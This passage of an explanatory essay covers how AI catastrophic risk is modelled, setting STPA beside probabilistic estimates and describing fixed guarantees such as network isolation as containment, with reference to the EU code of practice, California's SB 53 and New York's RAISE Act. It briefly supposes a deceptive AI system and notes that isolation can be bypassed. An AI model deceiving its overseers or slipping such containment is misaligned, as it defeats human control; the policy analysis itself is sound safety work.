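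Supporters of STPA regard probabilities for software and human decisions as guesses, and they have a point about the choices of a deceptive AI system. But STPA does not estimate how often an accident will happen, so a company cannot use it to decide which of 50 dangerous commands to deal with first. Touzet and colleagues list STPA with event trees and fault trees as tools for finding scenarios, and leave the estimates to a later step. This division is sensible, though the later estimates may still be guesses.

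### Guarantees as well as probabilities

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarine operations. They found that all five combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probabilities for the broader range of risks. American reactor owners, for example, have to keep their safety margins regardless of their risk calculations. Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for advanced AI. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

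Aviation offers a clear model for the probabilistic half. US regulators require catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. To support a claim that a system meets this limit, engineers can use tests of parts and records of similar aircraft.

The fixed half is harder for AI. Engineers know what a valve should do because they designed it, whereas developers train an AI system on data and cannot fully explain the result. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until such systems exist, the strongest guarantees probably concern a system's surroundings. A computer without a network connection cannot send data over the internet, whatever the AI system on it does. Like a reactor's containment, this isolation also protects against failures nobody predicted, unless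 something bypasses it, such as a person with a memory stick.

### What the law asks for

Lawmakers have begun to require risk assessments before experts have agreed on how to do them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories that develop the most advanced models to carry out risk modelling and risk estimation using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues note that the code does not define the term and that experts disagree on what it means, so a detailed simulation and a short table of bands might both qualify.

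California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish their assessments and their plans for reducing the risk. The law covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It sets no acceptable frequency for such harm comparable to the nuclear benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years, so two developers could publish the same estimate and reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable.

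New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to adopt and disclose plans for preventing severe harms, such as AI-assisted bioweapons and automated crime, and to report critical safety incidents. The reporting duty may be the most useful for risk modelling, because it could supply the records of near misses that the workshop participants found lacking, if the reports are detailed enough for an analyst to work out which safeguards failed and which held. The participants worried that companies would withhold such details for fear of lawsuits, and suggested legal protection for developers who report in good faith.
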